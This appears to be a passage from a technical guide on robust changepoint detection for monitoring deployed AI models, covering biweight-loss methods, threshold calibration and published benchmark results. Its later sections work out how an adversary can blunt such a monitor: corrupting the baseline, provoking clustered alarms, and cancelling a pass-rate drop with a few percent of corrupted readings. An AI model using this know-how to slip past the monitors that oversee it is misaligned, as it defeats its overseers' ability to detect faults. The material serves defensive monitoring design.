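Steps 2 and 3 prune candidate changepoints. Once the flat line has replaced every interval belonging to an earlier changepoint, the algorithm no longer has to consider that changepoint as the latest one. After the last reading, the algorithm looks up the most recent changepoint, then the one stored for the readings before that, and so on back to the start.

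The next table shows the costs at two points on the curve, levels 0 and 50, through four equal spikes and a return to normal. Costs are counted from the last baseline reading.

| Reading | Cost if the current level is 0 | Cost if the current level is 50 | Cheapest current level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 22.8 | 0 |
| 50 | 9 | 13.8 | 0 |
| 50 | 18 | 13.8 | 50 |
| 50 | 27 | 13.8 | 50 |
| 50 | 36 | 13.8 | 50 |
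| 0 | 27.6 | 22.8 | 50 |
| 0 | 27.6 | 31.8 | 0 |

At the first spike, the comparison in step 2 lowers the penalized loss at level 50 from 22.8 to 13.8, the penalty for a new segment. After the second spike, level 50 has a lower penalized loss than level 0. When the readings return to 0, the comparison lowers the penalized loss at level 0 from 36 to 27.6, the combined penalty for moving to 50 and back. The final segmentation therefore contains two changepoints.

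If the stream had returned to 0 after only two spikes, the next reading would have left the costs at 18 and 22.8, and the changepoint reported one reading earlier would have disappeared. An operator who acts on every reported changepoint would already have acted on this false one.

With the biweight loss, R-FPOP's worst-case running time can grow with n³ and its memory with n². Each reading adds two points at which the curve can change form, and between any two such points the curve can have a number of pieces proportional to t. The total number of pieces after t readings can therefore grow with t². For losses without a flat part, such as the Huber loss, the bounds are n for memory and n² for time.

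In practice the order of speed is reversed. On an ordinary laptop, Fearnhead and Rigaill segmented a million simulated readings with no changes in about 4 seconds using the biweight loss, about 200 using the Huber loss and about 500 using absolute error. With many changepoints, the time grew in proportion to the length of the stream. A million hourly readings would cover 114 years, so computing time is unlikely to matter for an hourly monitor.

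### When the method finds the right changepoints

Theorem 2.3 gives conditions under which the biweight method is consistent, meaning that it is almost certain to be right if the record is long enough. In its model, each reading is the level of its segment plus noise, Yₜ = μ + Zₜ. As the record gets longer, the number of changepoints, the segment levels and each changepoint's relative position in the record stay the same. The noise terms are independent and all have the same distribution.

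Fearnhead and Rigaill then place two conditions on the noise. The first is that the average loss must be lowest at the true level and clearly higher elsewhere. Measure θ from the true level, and let M(θ) be the average of min{(Z − θ)², K²}. For some positive constants c₁ and c₂,

M(θ) ≥ M(0) + min{c₁θ², c₂}.

For the second condition, let p be the probability that the noise exceeds K in either direction, and let s² be the average of Z² when it does not. Then

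K²(1 − 2p) − (1 − p)s² > 0.

The second condition holds if the noise distribution has a single peak at zero and fewer than 40% of readings lie beyond the cut-off. Their distance beyond the cut-off doesn't matter, so the theorem covers noise with infinite variance.

Finally, the penalty must exceed C₁ ln n for some constant C₁ but grow more slowly than n. Under these assumptions, the probability of finding the right number of changepoints, each within C₂ ln n readings of its true position, tends to 1.

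The proof has three parts:

- **No extra changepoints.** Fitting the noise more closely can reduce the loss by only a multiple of ln n for each additional changepoint. A large enough penalty outweighs that.
- **No missing changepoints.** Fitting one level across a real change adds a loss proportional to the length of the segments around it, which eventually exceeds any penalty that grows more slowly than n.
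- **Accurate positions.** Placing a changepoint more than C₂ ln n readings from the truth adds more loss than the noise can hide.

The theorem does not give values for C₁ and C₂. Fearnhead and Rigaill suggest starting from penalties that work well with squared error, but acknowledge that these may be too small to guarantee consistency. A penalty proportional to (ln n)¹⁺ᵋ, for some small positive ε unrelated to the contamination share, would avoid the problem. A larger penalty also lengthens the minimum segment. With β = 2 ln n and K = 3, two equal spikes at the end of a 1,000-reading record are enough for a changepoint, but a million-reading record needs four.

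Independence is the theorem's most important assumption for a monitor under attack. Outliers can be any size, but they must arrive at random, independently of one another and of when a real change occurs. An adversary who coordinates the injected readings violates this assumption. The theorem also covers only a complete record, so it does not give an average run length for a detector that raises alarms as readings come in.

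### Clipping readings inside a CUSUM

An older way to limit the effect of a spike is to clip each reading before it enters a CUSUM. In *Robust change point tests by bounded transformations*, Dürre and Fried (2019) note that without such a limit, a single outlier can make a change appear where there is none or hide a real one. They first subtract the median from each reading and divide by the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few outliers barely affect. They then clip the result to the range from −k to k. They cite k = 1.5 as a common suggestion for the related problem of estimating a level.

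*Exact Multiple Change-Point Detection Via Smallest Valid Partitioning* (Runge, Kostic and colleagues, 2026) uses ranks instead of clipped values, which removes the influence of a reading's size.

An experiment in Song (2025), *Robust tests for parameter change in conditionally heteroscedastic time series models*, measures how well outliers can hide a change. The variance of 300 simulated readings doubles halfway through, and without outliers, a CUSUM test on the squared readings detects the change 96% of the time. When about 1% of the readings move five units further from zero, the detection rate falls to 47%, because the test divides by an estimate of the noise, which the outliers inflate. Capping each squared reading at 9 raises the rate to 92% and makes almost no difference on clean data.

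The biweight loss doesn't work inside a CUSUM test of this kind, because the test adds up the slope of the loss at each reading and the biweight loss has zero slope beyond K. Dürre and Fried (2016) explain in *Robust change-point detection in panel data* that a function that returns to zero for extreme values can shrink a large real shift to nothing. Clipping avoids this because an extreme reading still counts as k. The penalised cost avoids it by fitting a new level to each candidate segment. After a large real shift, the new readings have a high loss at the old level and a low loss at the new one.

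Both approaches resist a single spike. With readings clipped at 3, Page's CUSUM from the first section gains at most 2.5 from any one reading, and its threshold is 5. The approaches differ when several outliers arrive together. Suppose the last five readings are 20, 95, 40, 130 and 70, or all 50. Clipping turns either sequence into five readings of 3, so the CUSUM raises an alarm at the third reading in both cases.

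| Last five readings | Clipped CUSUM | Biweight cost at the old level | Biweight cost with a new segment | Biweight result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50, 50, 50, 50 | Alarm | 45 | 13.8 | Change |
| 20, 95, 40, 130, 70 | Alarm | 45 | 49.8 | No change |

Fearnhead and Rigaill regard this as an advantage of the penalised cost, since readings that agree with one another are much better evidence of a new level than scattered ones. That is right if the scattered values come from a faulty sensor or a crashing script, but a model can also fail by becoming erratic. If response lengths started to vary around 50 with a standard deviation of 30, the biweight method would report a change only after two of the new readings fell within about 2.9 units of each other. That would typically take about six readings, whereas the clipped CUSUM would usually need three. An operator worried about erratic behaviour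 should monitor the spread of the readings as well as their level.

### Results with heavy-tailed noise

Fearnhead and Rigaill tested the losses on six simulated scenarios of 150 to 2,048 readings, with various segment lengths and shift sizes. The noise followed Student's t-distribution, which resembles a bell curve but produces extreme values more often. Extreme values become more common as a parameter called the degrees of freedom decreases, and the tests covered values of this parameter from 3 to 100. Fearnhead and Rigaill set K to three estimated standard deviations for the biweight loss and 1.345 for the Huber loss.

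When the noise had heavy tails, the biweight loss gave the most accurate estimate of the underlying level in almost every scenario. It also lost little accuracy when the noise was close to normal. The clipped CUSUM did well with heavy-tailed noise but was usually much less accurate than the other methods when the noise was close to normal. Squared error did badly with heavy-tailed noise.

One of the biweight loss's two clear failures was in scenario 4, where the level alternates between segments only slightly longer than the minimum and every odd-numbered segment has the same level. The method can fit this stream reasonably well by ignoring all the changepoints and treating the even-numbered segments as outliers, so it estimated the level poorly even when the noise was nearly normal. A model with an intermittent fault could produce a similar pattern, for example if a bad server kept joining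 and leaving the pool.

The other failure appeared when Fearnhead and Rigaill scored how well each inferred segmentation matched the true one. The biweight loss scored best in scenarios 1 and 2 but poorly in scenario 3, and the Huber loss scored best overall. The case for a bounded loss is therefore strongest when readings can take arbitrary values, as they can under attack, and weaker when the noise is only heavy-tailed.

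Another option is to remove outliers first and then use squared error. Fearnhead and Rigaill compared this with the biweight loss on simulated DNA profiles of 4,000 readings, with noise resampled from real data. They used a standard genetics package to smooth the outliers. Smoothing greatly improved the results with squared error, but the biweight loss still found more true changes for a given number of false ones in most settings.

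Another test of the biweight loss used radio signals from a wireless device. People walked near the device, and somebody tampered with it 22 minutes into the recording. With K set so that the minimum segment length was 20 seconds, the method detected only the tampering in all six series shown.

Later studies used heavier tails, with 2 degrees of freedom. Nearly one reading in ten then lies more than three units from the level, compared with about one in 370 for a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. *Drift vs Shift* (2022) compares R-FPOP with PELT, a widely used squared-error algorithm, on streams with one change. Precision is the share of reported changes that are real, recall is the share of real changes the method finds, and F1 combines the two on a scale from 0 to 1.

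| Size of shift | PELT precision | PELT recall | PELT F1 | R-FPOP precision | R-FPOP recall | R-FPOP F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

For the largest shift, the two methods found the real change about equally often, but about 16 of every 17 changes PELT reported were false. R-FPOP's advantage was smaller for smaller shifts. At a shift of 1, about two-thirds of R-FPOP's reported changes were also false. The noise here satisfies the conditions of Theorem 2.3, so long-run consistency is evidently a poor guide to performance on a record of ordinary length.

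Runge and colleagues found a similar weakness in streams of 1,000 readings with the same kind of noise. R-FPOP clearly beat squared error and detected more of the real changes than two rank-based methods, but it also reported noticeably more false ones. The rank-based methods had higher F1 scores in two of the four scenarios, including the one with no changes. One of them used the true number of segments to set its threshold, which gave it an unfair advantage, but the other performed almost as well without this information.

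With its default settings, R-FPOP can perform much worse on real data. *An Evaluation of Change Point Detection Algorithms* (2020) compares 14 methods on 37 real series in which human annotators had marked the changes. On the series with a single variable, R-FPOP with its default biweight settings had an average F1 of 0.48, compared with 0.65 for a method that never reports a change. R-FPOP tied for the best result on a borehole probe record with many outliers. But it reported many changes in a daily bank series with a repeating pattern, where no annotator had marked any.

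With the best settings for each series, R-FPOP's average F1 rose to 0.87, close to the highest score of any method. The search for those settings covered more than 2,400 combinations of loss, cut-off and penalty, and it picked the best using the annotators' answers, which an operator setting up a new monitor does not have.

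## Running the detector on live data and setting its parameters

R-FPOP's poor results with its default settings show how much its performance depends on K and β. The operator of a live monitor must choose both before any fault has occurred. The monitor also needs a rule for raising an alarm as readings arrive. Romano and colleagues' R-FOCuS, a version of their FOCuS algorithm for streams with outliers, provides one.

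### R-FOCuS, one reading at a time

R-FOCuS compares two descriptions of the readings so far: a single level throughout, or one level up to some point and another level after it. Let γ(y; θ) again be the biweight loss, with cap K². Let Nₙ be the lowest total loss that a single level can achieve on the first n readings. For every possible current level θ, the algorithm stores Qₙ(θ), the lowest total loss with at most one changepoint and a final level of θ. The update is

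Qₙ(θ) = min{Nₙ, Qₙ₋₁(θ) + γ(yₙ; θ)}.

As in R-FPOP, one term continues the current segment and the other, here Nₙ, allows a new segment to start with the next reading. The test statistic is the loss that one changepoint would save,

Sₙ = Nₙ − min over θ of Qₙ(θ),

and the alarm goes off when Sₙ reaches a threshold λ, which plays the part of the penalty β. Romano and colleagues write K for the cap itself, so their K is K² here. Their printed formula also has half the level where squared error requires the level, apparently by mistake.

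Isolated spikes don't accumulate in R-FOCuS. In the earlier example with K = 3 and a baseline of 0, a spike of 50 raises Sₙ to 9, and each further reading of 50 in an unbroken run adds another 9. If the reading after the first spike is 0, however, Sₙ falls back to 0, because a new segment at level 50 would fit one reading and miss the other. In Page's CUSUM, the 520-word batch left the statistic elevated, which made a second alarm easier to trigger.

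As with the minimum segment length, an alarm requires at least λ/K² readings from the new level. R-FOCuS fits both the old level and the shift size, so unlike Page's recursion, it doesn't require either in advance.

Romano and colleagues prove that this kind of search needs little computation with squared error. It only has to store changepoints at corners of the convex hull of the running total (the shape a rubber band would take around its graph). For independent noise, the expected number of corners on one side of the hull after n readings is at most ln n + 1, which is less than 15 for a million readings. The proof relies on the fact that squared error depends on the readings only through their sums. This is not true of the biweight loss, and they could not find a bound on the expected number of candidates for it. In simulations of up to 50,000 readings, the computation per update still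 grew only like ln n, with a larger overhead than for squared error.

Those simulations used random noise, not readings chosen to slow the computation. This difference hardly matters for an hourly monitor, but an operator who processes thousands of readings a second should put a time limit on each update.

The original R package, *FOCuS*, can handle isolated outliers. Its successor is faster and available in both R and Python. In *focus and focus-cpt*, Romano, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain that the successor covers normal, count, pass/fail, non-parametric and autocorrelated streams, but they don't list the biweight loss among its models.

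### A test on Amazon servers

Romano and colleagues tested R-FOCuS on records of processor use from Amazon servers, in which experts had marked the anomalies. The records belong to the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark and contain many isolated outliers. The team compared R-FOCuS with Numenta HTM, a neural-network detector that had the best results on these data at the time. A detector could set its parameters using the first 15% of each record, which contained no anomalies.

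| Detector | Precision | Recall | False detections | Time for 3,000 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-FOCuS | 0.58 | 0.82 | 7 | About 2 milliseconds |
| Numenta HTM | 0.50 | 0.76 | 13 | 4 minutes |

The paper's text swaps the usual definitions of precision and recall. It describes precision as the share of true anomalies that a detector finds, and recall as the share of detections that are real. R-FOCuS is ahead on both measures whichever definitions are used, but it is unclear from the paper whether 58% or 82% of its alarms were real, which an operator would want to know.

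The evidence is also limited, because each detector missed an anomaly that the other caught, and a few events could explain the difference in scores. A detection counted as correct if it fell within 5% of the record's length on either side of the anomaly. For a record of 4,000 hourly readings, that is 200 readings, or more than eight days. The scores are therefore a poor measure of delay, and HTM was in fact slightly quicker on all but one record.

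After an alarm, R-FOCuS restarted from the estimated changepoint, so it kept the readings between the change and the alarm. To prevent bursts of false alarms, Romano and colleagues also multiplied the threshold by ln τ / ln(τ − τ′), where τ is the latest changepoint and τ′ the one before it. The threshold rises by 11% if the changepoints are at readings 500 and 1,000, but triples if they are at 990 and 1,000. An adversary who can provoke two alarms close together would therefore make the monitor much less sensitive afterwards. On a deployed model, it is safer to have a person confirm each alarm and to restart from the original baseline if a rollback has restored the old behaviour.

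### Noise scale, cut-off, threshold

The operator has to set the noise scale σ first, then K, which is a multiple of σ, and then the threshold, which depends on both.

**The noise scale.** The ordinary standard deviation is unsuitable because outliers inflate it. The usual robust estimate is

σ̂ = 1.4826 × median of |yₜ − m|,

where m is the median of the readings. The median in this formula is the median absolute deviation, and the factor 1.4826 makes the result equal the standard deviation when the readings follow a bell curve. For the ten response-length readings with one spike in the first section, the standard deviation is 39 words with the 520-word batch and 11 without it. The robust estimate is 12 with the batch and 9 without it. Ten readings are far too few for a baseline, however. The standard error of σ̂ is about 1.17σ/√n, so 500 readings give σ to within about 5%.

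If the level moved during the baseline period, this formula counts part of the movement as noise. Fearnhead and Rigaill avoid this by using the differences between successive readings, because a level shift affects only one of them. The difference between two independent readings has a standard deviation of √2·σ, so the estimate has to be divided by √2 to give σ.

Fearnhead and Rigaill suggest setting the cut-off, K, at 2 to 3 times σ̂. About one ordinary reading in 22 lies beyond the cut-off at 2σ, and about one in 370 at 3σ.

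A reasonable first guess for the threshold λ is 2σ² ln(average run length). This is the CUSUM threshold from the first section, doubled because Sₙ measures squared error and the CUSUM adds half of it. For one false alarm in a year of hourly readings (8,760), the guess is 18.2σ². The operator then corrects it by replaying clean data.

To choose a threshold for their squared-error detector, Romano, Ward and colleagues generate many streams with no change, run the detector on each with an infinite threshold, and record the largest value that the statistic reaches. In their example, they used 500 streams of 100,000 normal readings and a detector that looks only for rises, and the 99th percentile of these maxima was 31.2. Using this value as the threshold gives a 1% chance of a false alarm in 100,000 readings. If false alarms arrive at a steady rate, the average run length is about ten million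 readings. The first guess at the threshold for that run length would have been 32.2.

To get an average run length of N, an operator can use streams of length N and set the threshold at the 37th percentile of the recorded maxima. This works because, if false alarms occur at a steady rate averaging one every N readings, the chance of no false alarm in N readings is 1/e, or about 37%.

Real baselines are rarely long enough to replay directly. A thousand hourly readings cover six weeks, and a target of one false alarm a year needs many replays of a year each. Resampling can supply them. *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) sets out one version for a CUSUM:

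1. Draw blocks of consecutive scores from the calibration period and join them into a path of length N. Blocks preserve some of the dependence between neighbouring readings, which drawing single readings would destroy.
2. Run the detector along the path and record its maximum.
3. Repeat many times, and choose the lowest threshold that keeps the share of paths with an alarm within the budget.
4. If no threshold does so, reject the configuration.

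Few ready-made tools exist for this. *gridcp* (Moen, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) is a Python package that can calibrate a threshold to a chosen average run length or false-alarm probability, with or without a model of the noise. None of its nine built-in tests uses the biweight loss, so an operator using R-FOCuS would have to write the replay loop.

Replays also reveal repeated outliers, which a formula based on the bell curve cannot account for. Suppose a scoring script crashes at random and returns zero for 1% of readings. The zeros are identical, so a run of them looks like a new level. A false alarm will come about once in 10,000 readings if two zeros in a row are enough to trigger it, and about once in a million if it takes three. With K = 3σ and λ = 18.2σ², the ratio λ/K² is just above 2, so an alarm takes three zeros, but at K = 3.1σ it would take only two.

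### The price of caution in the well-log data

Fearnhead and Rigaill's best-known example uses readings from a probe that measures the surrounding rock as engineers lower it into a borehole. The readings jump when the probe enters a new type of rock, and engineers want to know at once so they can adjust the drill. Occasionally the probe malfunctions briefly and produces a cluster of very low readings.

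For this record, Fearnhead and Rigaill set K = 2σ and β = 70σ². The penalty β is far above the usual 2σ² ln n (about 14σ² for a thousand readings) because neighbouring readings are correlated. The cap K² is 4σ², so the minimum segment length is 70/4 = 17.5 readings. R-FPOP found all the obvious changes and reported none at the clusters of outliers. When they fed it the readings one at a time, it detected each change 21 to 27 readings late, except the last and least pronounced, which took 40.

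These delays follow from the loss and the penalty. After a very large shift, each new reading adds the maximum loss of 4σ² when measured against the old level. Measured against the new level, it still adds 0.92σ² on average, assuming Gaussian noise and the same cap on the loss. A changepoint therefore reduces the loss by about 3.08σ² per reading, and it takes 70/3.08 ≈ 23 readings to offset the penalty. For a shift of 1.8σ, the reduction is only about 1.73σ² per reading, which gives a delay of 40 readings.

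The same calculation shows how choosing a different K would have changed the results with the penalty fixed at 70σ². It assumes independent normal noise and a long record before the change.

| K | Minimum segment length | Equal outliers in a row that cause an alarm | Delay after a very large shift | Delay after a shift of 1σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 17.5 | 18 | 23 | 105 |
| 3σ | 7.8 | 8 | 9 | 74 |
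| 4σ | 4.4 | 5 | 5 | 70 |

Raising K from 2σ to 3σ cuts the delay for large shifts by more than half and the delay for small ones by almost a third. However, a malfunction then has to repeat the same value only eight times, instead of eighteen, to cause a false alarm. Raising K beyond 3σ would barely shorten the delay for small shifts, since squared error would also take 70 readings to detect a shift of 1σ.

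An operator can also decide how many similar readings would be convincing evidence of a real change, then set the parameters to match. An operator who will wait for at most eight hourly readings after a severe fault can't use K = 2σ with this penalty, even though it worked well on the borehole data.

### When readings are passes, failures or rare events

These rules assume that readings scatter smoothly around a level, so they don't work when each reading is the result of one test question, scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

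At a pass rate of 80%, σ is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4, so K = 3σ is 1.2. Readings and levels both lie between 0 and 1, so a reading can't be more than 1 away from the level. The cap therefore never applies, and the method is identical to squared error, which is harmless on such readings. With K = 3σ, the cap affects the rarer result only when its rate falls below 10%.

Below that rate, the cap can hide even a large increase in how often an event occurs. Suppose a monitor records a 1 whenever a response contains a dangerous instruction, which normally happens in 1% of responses. Then σ is about 0.1 and K about 0.3. Every event is beyond the cut-off from any level near 0, so each adds the same K² to the loss. The best-fitting level is therefore exactly 0, with the events treated as outliers. If the rate rises to 10%, the best-fitting level is still 0, so adding a changepoint at the rise does not reduce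 the loss and the detector misses the tenfold increase. The level stays at 0 until more than half of responses contain a dangerous instruction.

The detector would respond only to chance clusters of events. With λ = 18.2σ², it needs a stretch with three more events than other responses. At a 1% rate this happens about once in a million responses, and at 10% about once in a thousand. A CUSUM for pass/fail data, designed to detect a rise to 10% and with an average run length of 8,760, would detect the change in about 63 responses, according to the delay rule from the first section.

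The robust estimate of σ fails on such streams too. At a pass rate of 80%, more than half of the readings are 1, so the median is 1 and the median absolute deviation is 0. Taking differences doesn't help, because two successive results differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. If σ̂ is 0, then so are K and any threshold proportional to σ̂². Romano, Ward and colleagues had a similar problem with basketball scores, where a few games with the same points difference gave an estimated variance of zero, so they did not let the estimate fall below 1.

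Counting results in batches fixes most of this problem. With 50 questions per batch and a pass rate of 80%, the count averages 40 and has a standard deviation of 2.8, so K is 8.5. If the scoring script crashes and the batch records no passes, the count is 14 standard deviations below average. Its loss is 9σ², compared with 200σ² under squared error.

Rare events need larger batches. In batches of 50 responses at a 1% rate, 61% of the counts are zero, and σ̂ is still 0. Batches of 500 average five events, with a standard deviation of 2.2. But counts are whole numbers, and almost exactly half of them lie within 1 of the median, so the median absolute deviation is 1 or 2 depending on the sample, which makes σ̂ either 1.5 or 3.0. A better estimate is σ = √(mp(1 − p)), where m is the batch size and p is the typical rate, taken from the median count. This formula suits live traffic, where each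 result has roughly the same chance of being an event. It overstates the noise on a fixed set of questions, some of which nearly always pass, so repeated runs of an unchanged model give a better figure there.

Batches of 100 are a workable compromise for the dangerous-instruction monitor when σ comes from the formula. After a rise to 10%, the count averages 10 instead of 1. The new counts also vary three times as much as the old ones, so even the correct new level fits them loosely, and the alarm takes about five batches, or 500 responses, compared with 63 for the CUSUM designed for single results. Lancaster University's *How to Perform Online (or Real-Time) Changepoint Detection in R* demonstrates detectors for counts and describes similar options for pass/fail results. These detectors are the better choice when only individual results can go wrong. The biweight loss is worth its extra delay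 when a fault can spoil a whole batch, but batching has the drawback of spreading a few corrupted responses over many readings.

Thresholds do not carry over from one kind of detector to another. In the Lancaster guide, a stream of counts whose average rises from 10 to 15 gives a statistic of 6,426 under a normal model with a variance of 1, and 262 under a model for counts. An operator who changes the model has to recalibrate the threshold.

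### A corrupted baseline

The operator calculates both the cut-off K and the threshold λ from the baseline readings, so anyone who can influence those readings can weaken the monitor before it starts. Suppose the operator sets K = 3σ̂ and λ = 18.2σ̂². If corruption doubles σ̂, the cut-off doubles and the threshold quadruples. The minimum number of readings for an alarm, λ/K², stays the same because σ̂ cancels. An operator who checks only that number will find nothing wrong, even though small shifts now take about four times as long to detect.

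The median absolute deviation limits this damage but doesn't prevent it. An adversary can inflate σ̂ by placing readings far from the median on both sides, or shrink it by placing them at the median. The table shows the effect when the other readings are normally distributed.

| Share of baseline corrupted | σ̂/σ, readings far away | Threshold multiplied by | σ̂/σ, readings on the median | Threshold multiplied by |
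|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.13 | 1.3 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| 20% | 1.32 | 1.7 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| 30% | 1.58 | 2.5 | 0.54 | 0.29 |

A higher threshold delays the detection of small drifts, but false alarms become roughly exponentially more frequent as the threshold falls. An attacker who sends typical requests is much harder to notice than one who sends strange ones. Estimating σ from differences makes it easier to inflate σ̂ by planting outliers in the baseline, because each isolated outlier affects two differences. Corrupting 10% of the baseline then inflates σ̂ by about 30% instead of 13%.

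Replaying a corrupted baseline to set the threshold can do more harm than a bad σ̂. In the server test, Romano and colleagues set the initial threshold at 1.5 times the largest statistic in the first 15% of the record, and a maximum has no resistance to outliers. With K = 3σ, five equal extreme readings in a row push the statistic to 45σ² and the threshold to 67.5σ². If the largest value would otherwise have been 12σ², giving a threshold of 18σ², small shifts now take almost four times as long to detect. Block resampling copies such a cluster into many of the replays.

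Errors in the baseline can impair detection even when no adversary caused them. Romano, Ward and colleagues warn that a small change in the variance of the reference data moves the threshold enough to delay detection or cause false alarms. Errors in the estimated level can also slow detection. Romano and colleagues simulated 100 parallel streams, one of which shifted by half a standard deviation. A detector called ocd took 95 readings on average to detect the shift when it was given the true old levels, and 336 when it used levels estimated from 500 readings per stream. Their own squared-error detector, which keeps refining its estimate of the old level as readings arrive, took 121.

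The best protection is a baseline that outsiders cannot influence. For private test prompts, staff can run the whole set repeatedly on a model version they have already examined. For live traffic, several precautions make corruption harder:

- Collect the baseline in separate periods, such as seven days spread over two months. Estimate σ for each day and use the median of the seven estimates, so that an adversary has to distort at least four days.
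- Compare σ̂ with the ordinary standard deviation, with the estimate from differences and, for counts, with the formula. A large disagreement is a reason to look at the individual readings.
- Run the detector over the baseline itself, with σ and K taken from an earlier period, and have someone inspect any cluster of similar outliers before it enters a replay.
- Set upper and lower limits for σ̂ in advance, based on earlier versions of the model.

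σ, K and the threshold should stay fixed once the operator has accepted a baseline. If the monitor recalculates them every week from recent traffic, an adversary can gradually widen the cut-off, and so can slow, real drift. A new model version needs a new baseline. While staff collect it, they can keep using the old settings on the private tests, where a deliberate change of level is easy to recognise.

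## What an adversary can do with many moderate outliers

A cap limits how much one reading can add to the total loss, but many moderate outliers can still add up. If one reading in ten lies three standard deviations above the level, the average rises by 0.3 standard deviations. A CUSUM designed to detect a real shift of that size, with an average run length of 10,000, would raise a false alarm after about 200 readings. The harm an adversary can do this way depends mainly on the share of readings that are corrupt, ε, and on who chooses which ones.

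### A budget of corrupted readings

In 1964 Peter Huber proposed what became the standard model of outliers. Each reading comes from the ordinary distribution F with probability 1 − ε, and from some other distribution H with probability ε. In *Adversarially robust change point detection*, Li and Yu let both distributions vary with time, so that reading i has the distribution

(1 − εᵢ)Fᵢ + εᵢHᵢ, with εᵢ ≤ ε < 1/2.

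Fᵢ describes the model's ordinary behaviour. Its mean is the true level, which changes only at a changepoint, and its variance is at most σ². The adversary knows when the true level changes and can choose any distribution Hᵢ for each reading. The corrupted readings are selected at random, as if by flipping a biased coin, and the adversary chooses their values.

Fearnhead and Rigaill's consistency theorem requires all outliers to come from one fixed distribution, so their distribution is the same before and after a changepoint. Li and Yu's model allows it to differ, so an adversary can use outliers to mask the change.

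A stronger adversary also chooses which readings to corrupt. Suppose ε is 5% and the stream has 1,000 readings. If each reading is corrupted independently with probability ε, three corrupted readings in a row occur in only about one stream in eight. An adversary who chooses the readings could corrupt 50 in a row, and no detector could distinguish that from a real fault lasting 50 readings. Li and Yu point out that, in a stream of n readings, an adversary can also shift the apparent position of a real changepoint by εn readings by corrupting the εn readings next to it.

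*Offline Change Detection under Contamination* (Bhatt, Fang and Li, 2022) uses a model between these two. The adversary may change at most a fixed share of the readings in any stretch longer than a minimum that grows with ln n. This rules out the block of 50. The corrupted readings may depend on one another and on the ordinary ones, but the model excludes an adversary who knows the whole record and sets out to hide the changepoints. Bhatt and colleagues call this "weakly adversarial" contamination.

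An operator can influence which model applies. If the monitor scores every conversation, users decide when their readings arrive, so a group of them can supply every reading in a given hour. If it scores a random sample, and each account can supply only a small part of that sample, the coin model fits fairly well. Sampling therefore weakens the adversary even if the corrupted share stays the same.

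### Cancelling a fall in the pass rate

Suppose a monitor scores live conversations as passes or failures, and the true pass rate falls from 80% to 77%. An adversary controls 2.9% of the readings, picked at random, throughout the record. These readings all fail before the change and all pass after it. The observed pass rate is then

- before the change: 0.971 × 0.80 + 0.029 × 0 = 77.7%
- after the change: 0.971 × 0.77 + 0.029 × 1 = 77.7%.

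If the readings are independent, the pass rate determines the distribution of such a stream. The distribution is therefore the same before and after the change, and no detector can find the changepoint from the results alone, however long it runs. A cap makes no difference because every reading is a 0 or a 1.

An adversary who is active only after the change must corrupt about 13% of the readings to cancel the fall in the pass rate. Of the readings this adversary turns into passes, 77% would have passed anyway. An adversary who can choose which readings to corrupt needs fewer, because they can change only failures. The table gives the smallest share of corrupted readings that cancels a fall completely.

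| Pass rate falls from 80% to | Random readings, before and after | Random readings, after only | Chosen readings, before and after | Chosen readings, after only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | 1.0% | 4.8% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 77% | 2.9% | 13% | 1.5% | 3% |
| 70% | 9.1% | 33% | 5% | 10% |
| 60% | 17% | 50% | 10% | 20% |

An adversary who can corrupt readings on both sides needs only a small share of them, which is another reason to protect the baseline. If staff can guarantee that the baseline is clean, an adversary limited to random readings needs a share more than four times as large to hide the three-point fall.

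An operator can also use the calculation to decide what size of fall the monitor can be relied on to detect. If up to a share ε of the readings, picked at random, may be corrupt, the monitor cannot be guaranteed to detect a fall smaller than ε/(1 − ε), which is about 1 percentage point at ε = 1% and 11 points at ε = 10%.

Corrupting a smaller share of readings slows detection. With 1.5% corrupted on both sides, about half of the three-point fall remains visible, and by the delay rule detection takes about 14,000 readings instead of 3,300. An adversary who can corrupt 2.9% of readings can also create a false alarm. Switching those readings from passing to failing lowers the observed rate by 2.9 points even if the true rate stays at 80%.

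This assumes the detector uses only the passes and failures. An operator who also records which account produced each reading may notice that a small group of accounts changed in the opposite direction from the rest.

### A lower limit for every detector

Li and Yu prove that some cancellation of this kind is unavoidable. Let L be the length of the shortest segment in a record of n readings. Leaving out a term that is usually smaller than the others, their result is that no method is consistent if

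κ/σ < max{2√ε, √(ln n / L)}.

For any method, there is a stream satisfying this condition on which the expected error in locating the changepoints is at least an eighth of the record's length. The proof covers long records whose shortest segment is at most a quarter of the whole.

The square root comes from streams in which rare large readings account for the whole shift. Suppose an agent's ordinary sessions never contain a failed tool call. After a fault, one ordinary session in ten contains ten failed calls, so the average rises from 0 to 1. An adversary controls a tenth of all sessions. Before the fault, the adversary's sessions contain ten failed calls each, and after it, they behave like ordinary sessions. In both periods, one session in ten has ten failed calls and the rest have none, so the two periods are statistically identical even though the true average has risen.

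In this example, σ is 3 after the fault, so the adversary has hidden a shift of a third of a standard deviation. In general, the adversary can use this construction to hide shifts of up to σ√(ε/(1 − ε)). A symmetrical version, with rare low readings before the change and rare high ones after it, can hide shifts about twice as large, which reaches Li and Yu's limit.

| Contamination share | Shifts that an adversary can hide in the worst case |
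|---|---|
| 1% | up to 0.20σ |
| 5% | up to 0.45σ |
| 10% | up to 0.63σ |
| 20% | up to 0.89σ |

More data does not help detect these shifts, because a coordinated bias does not average out as noise does. At ε = 10%, a year of readings after the change may be no more useful than a month. In a clean stream, an operator who waits long enough can detect a shift of almost any size.

The other term in the condition, √(ln n / L), is the limit that ordinary noise sets without any adversary. When ε is small relative to ln(n)/L, this term is the larger of the two, and the corrupted readings do not change the order of magnitude of the smallest detectable shift, whatever their values. For a year of hourly readings, ln n is about 9. If the shortest segment is a month, noise alone hides shifts below about 0.11σ, and the contamination share has to exceed about 0.3% to raise that limit. If the shortest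 segment is a week, noise hides shifts below about 0.23σ, and the share has to exceed 1.4%. These figures are only a guide, because the theory gives orders of magnitude for long records.

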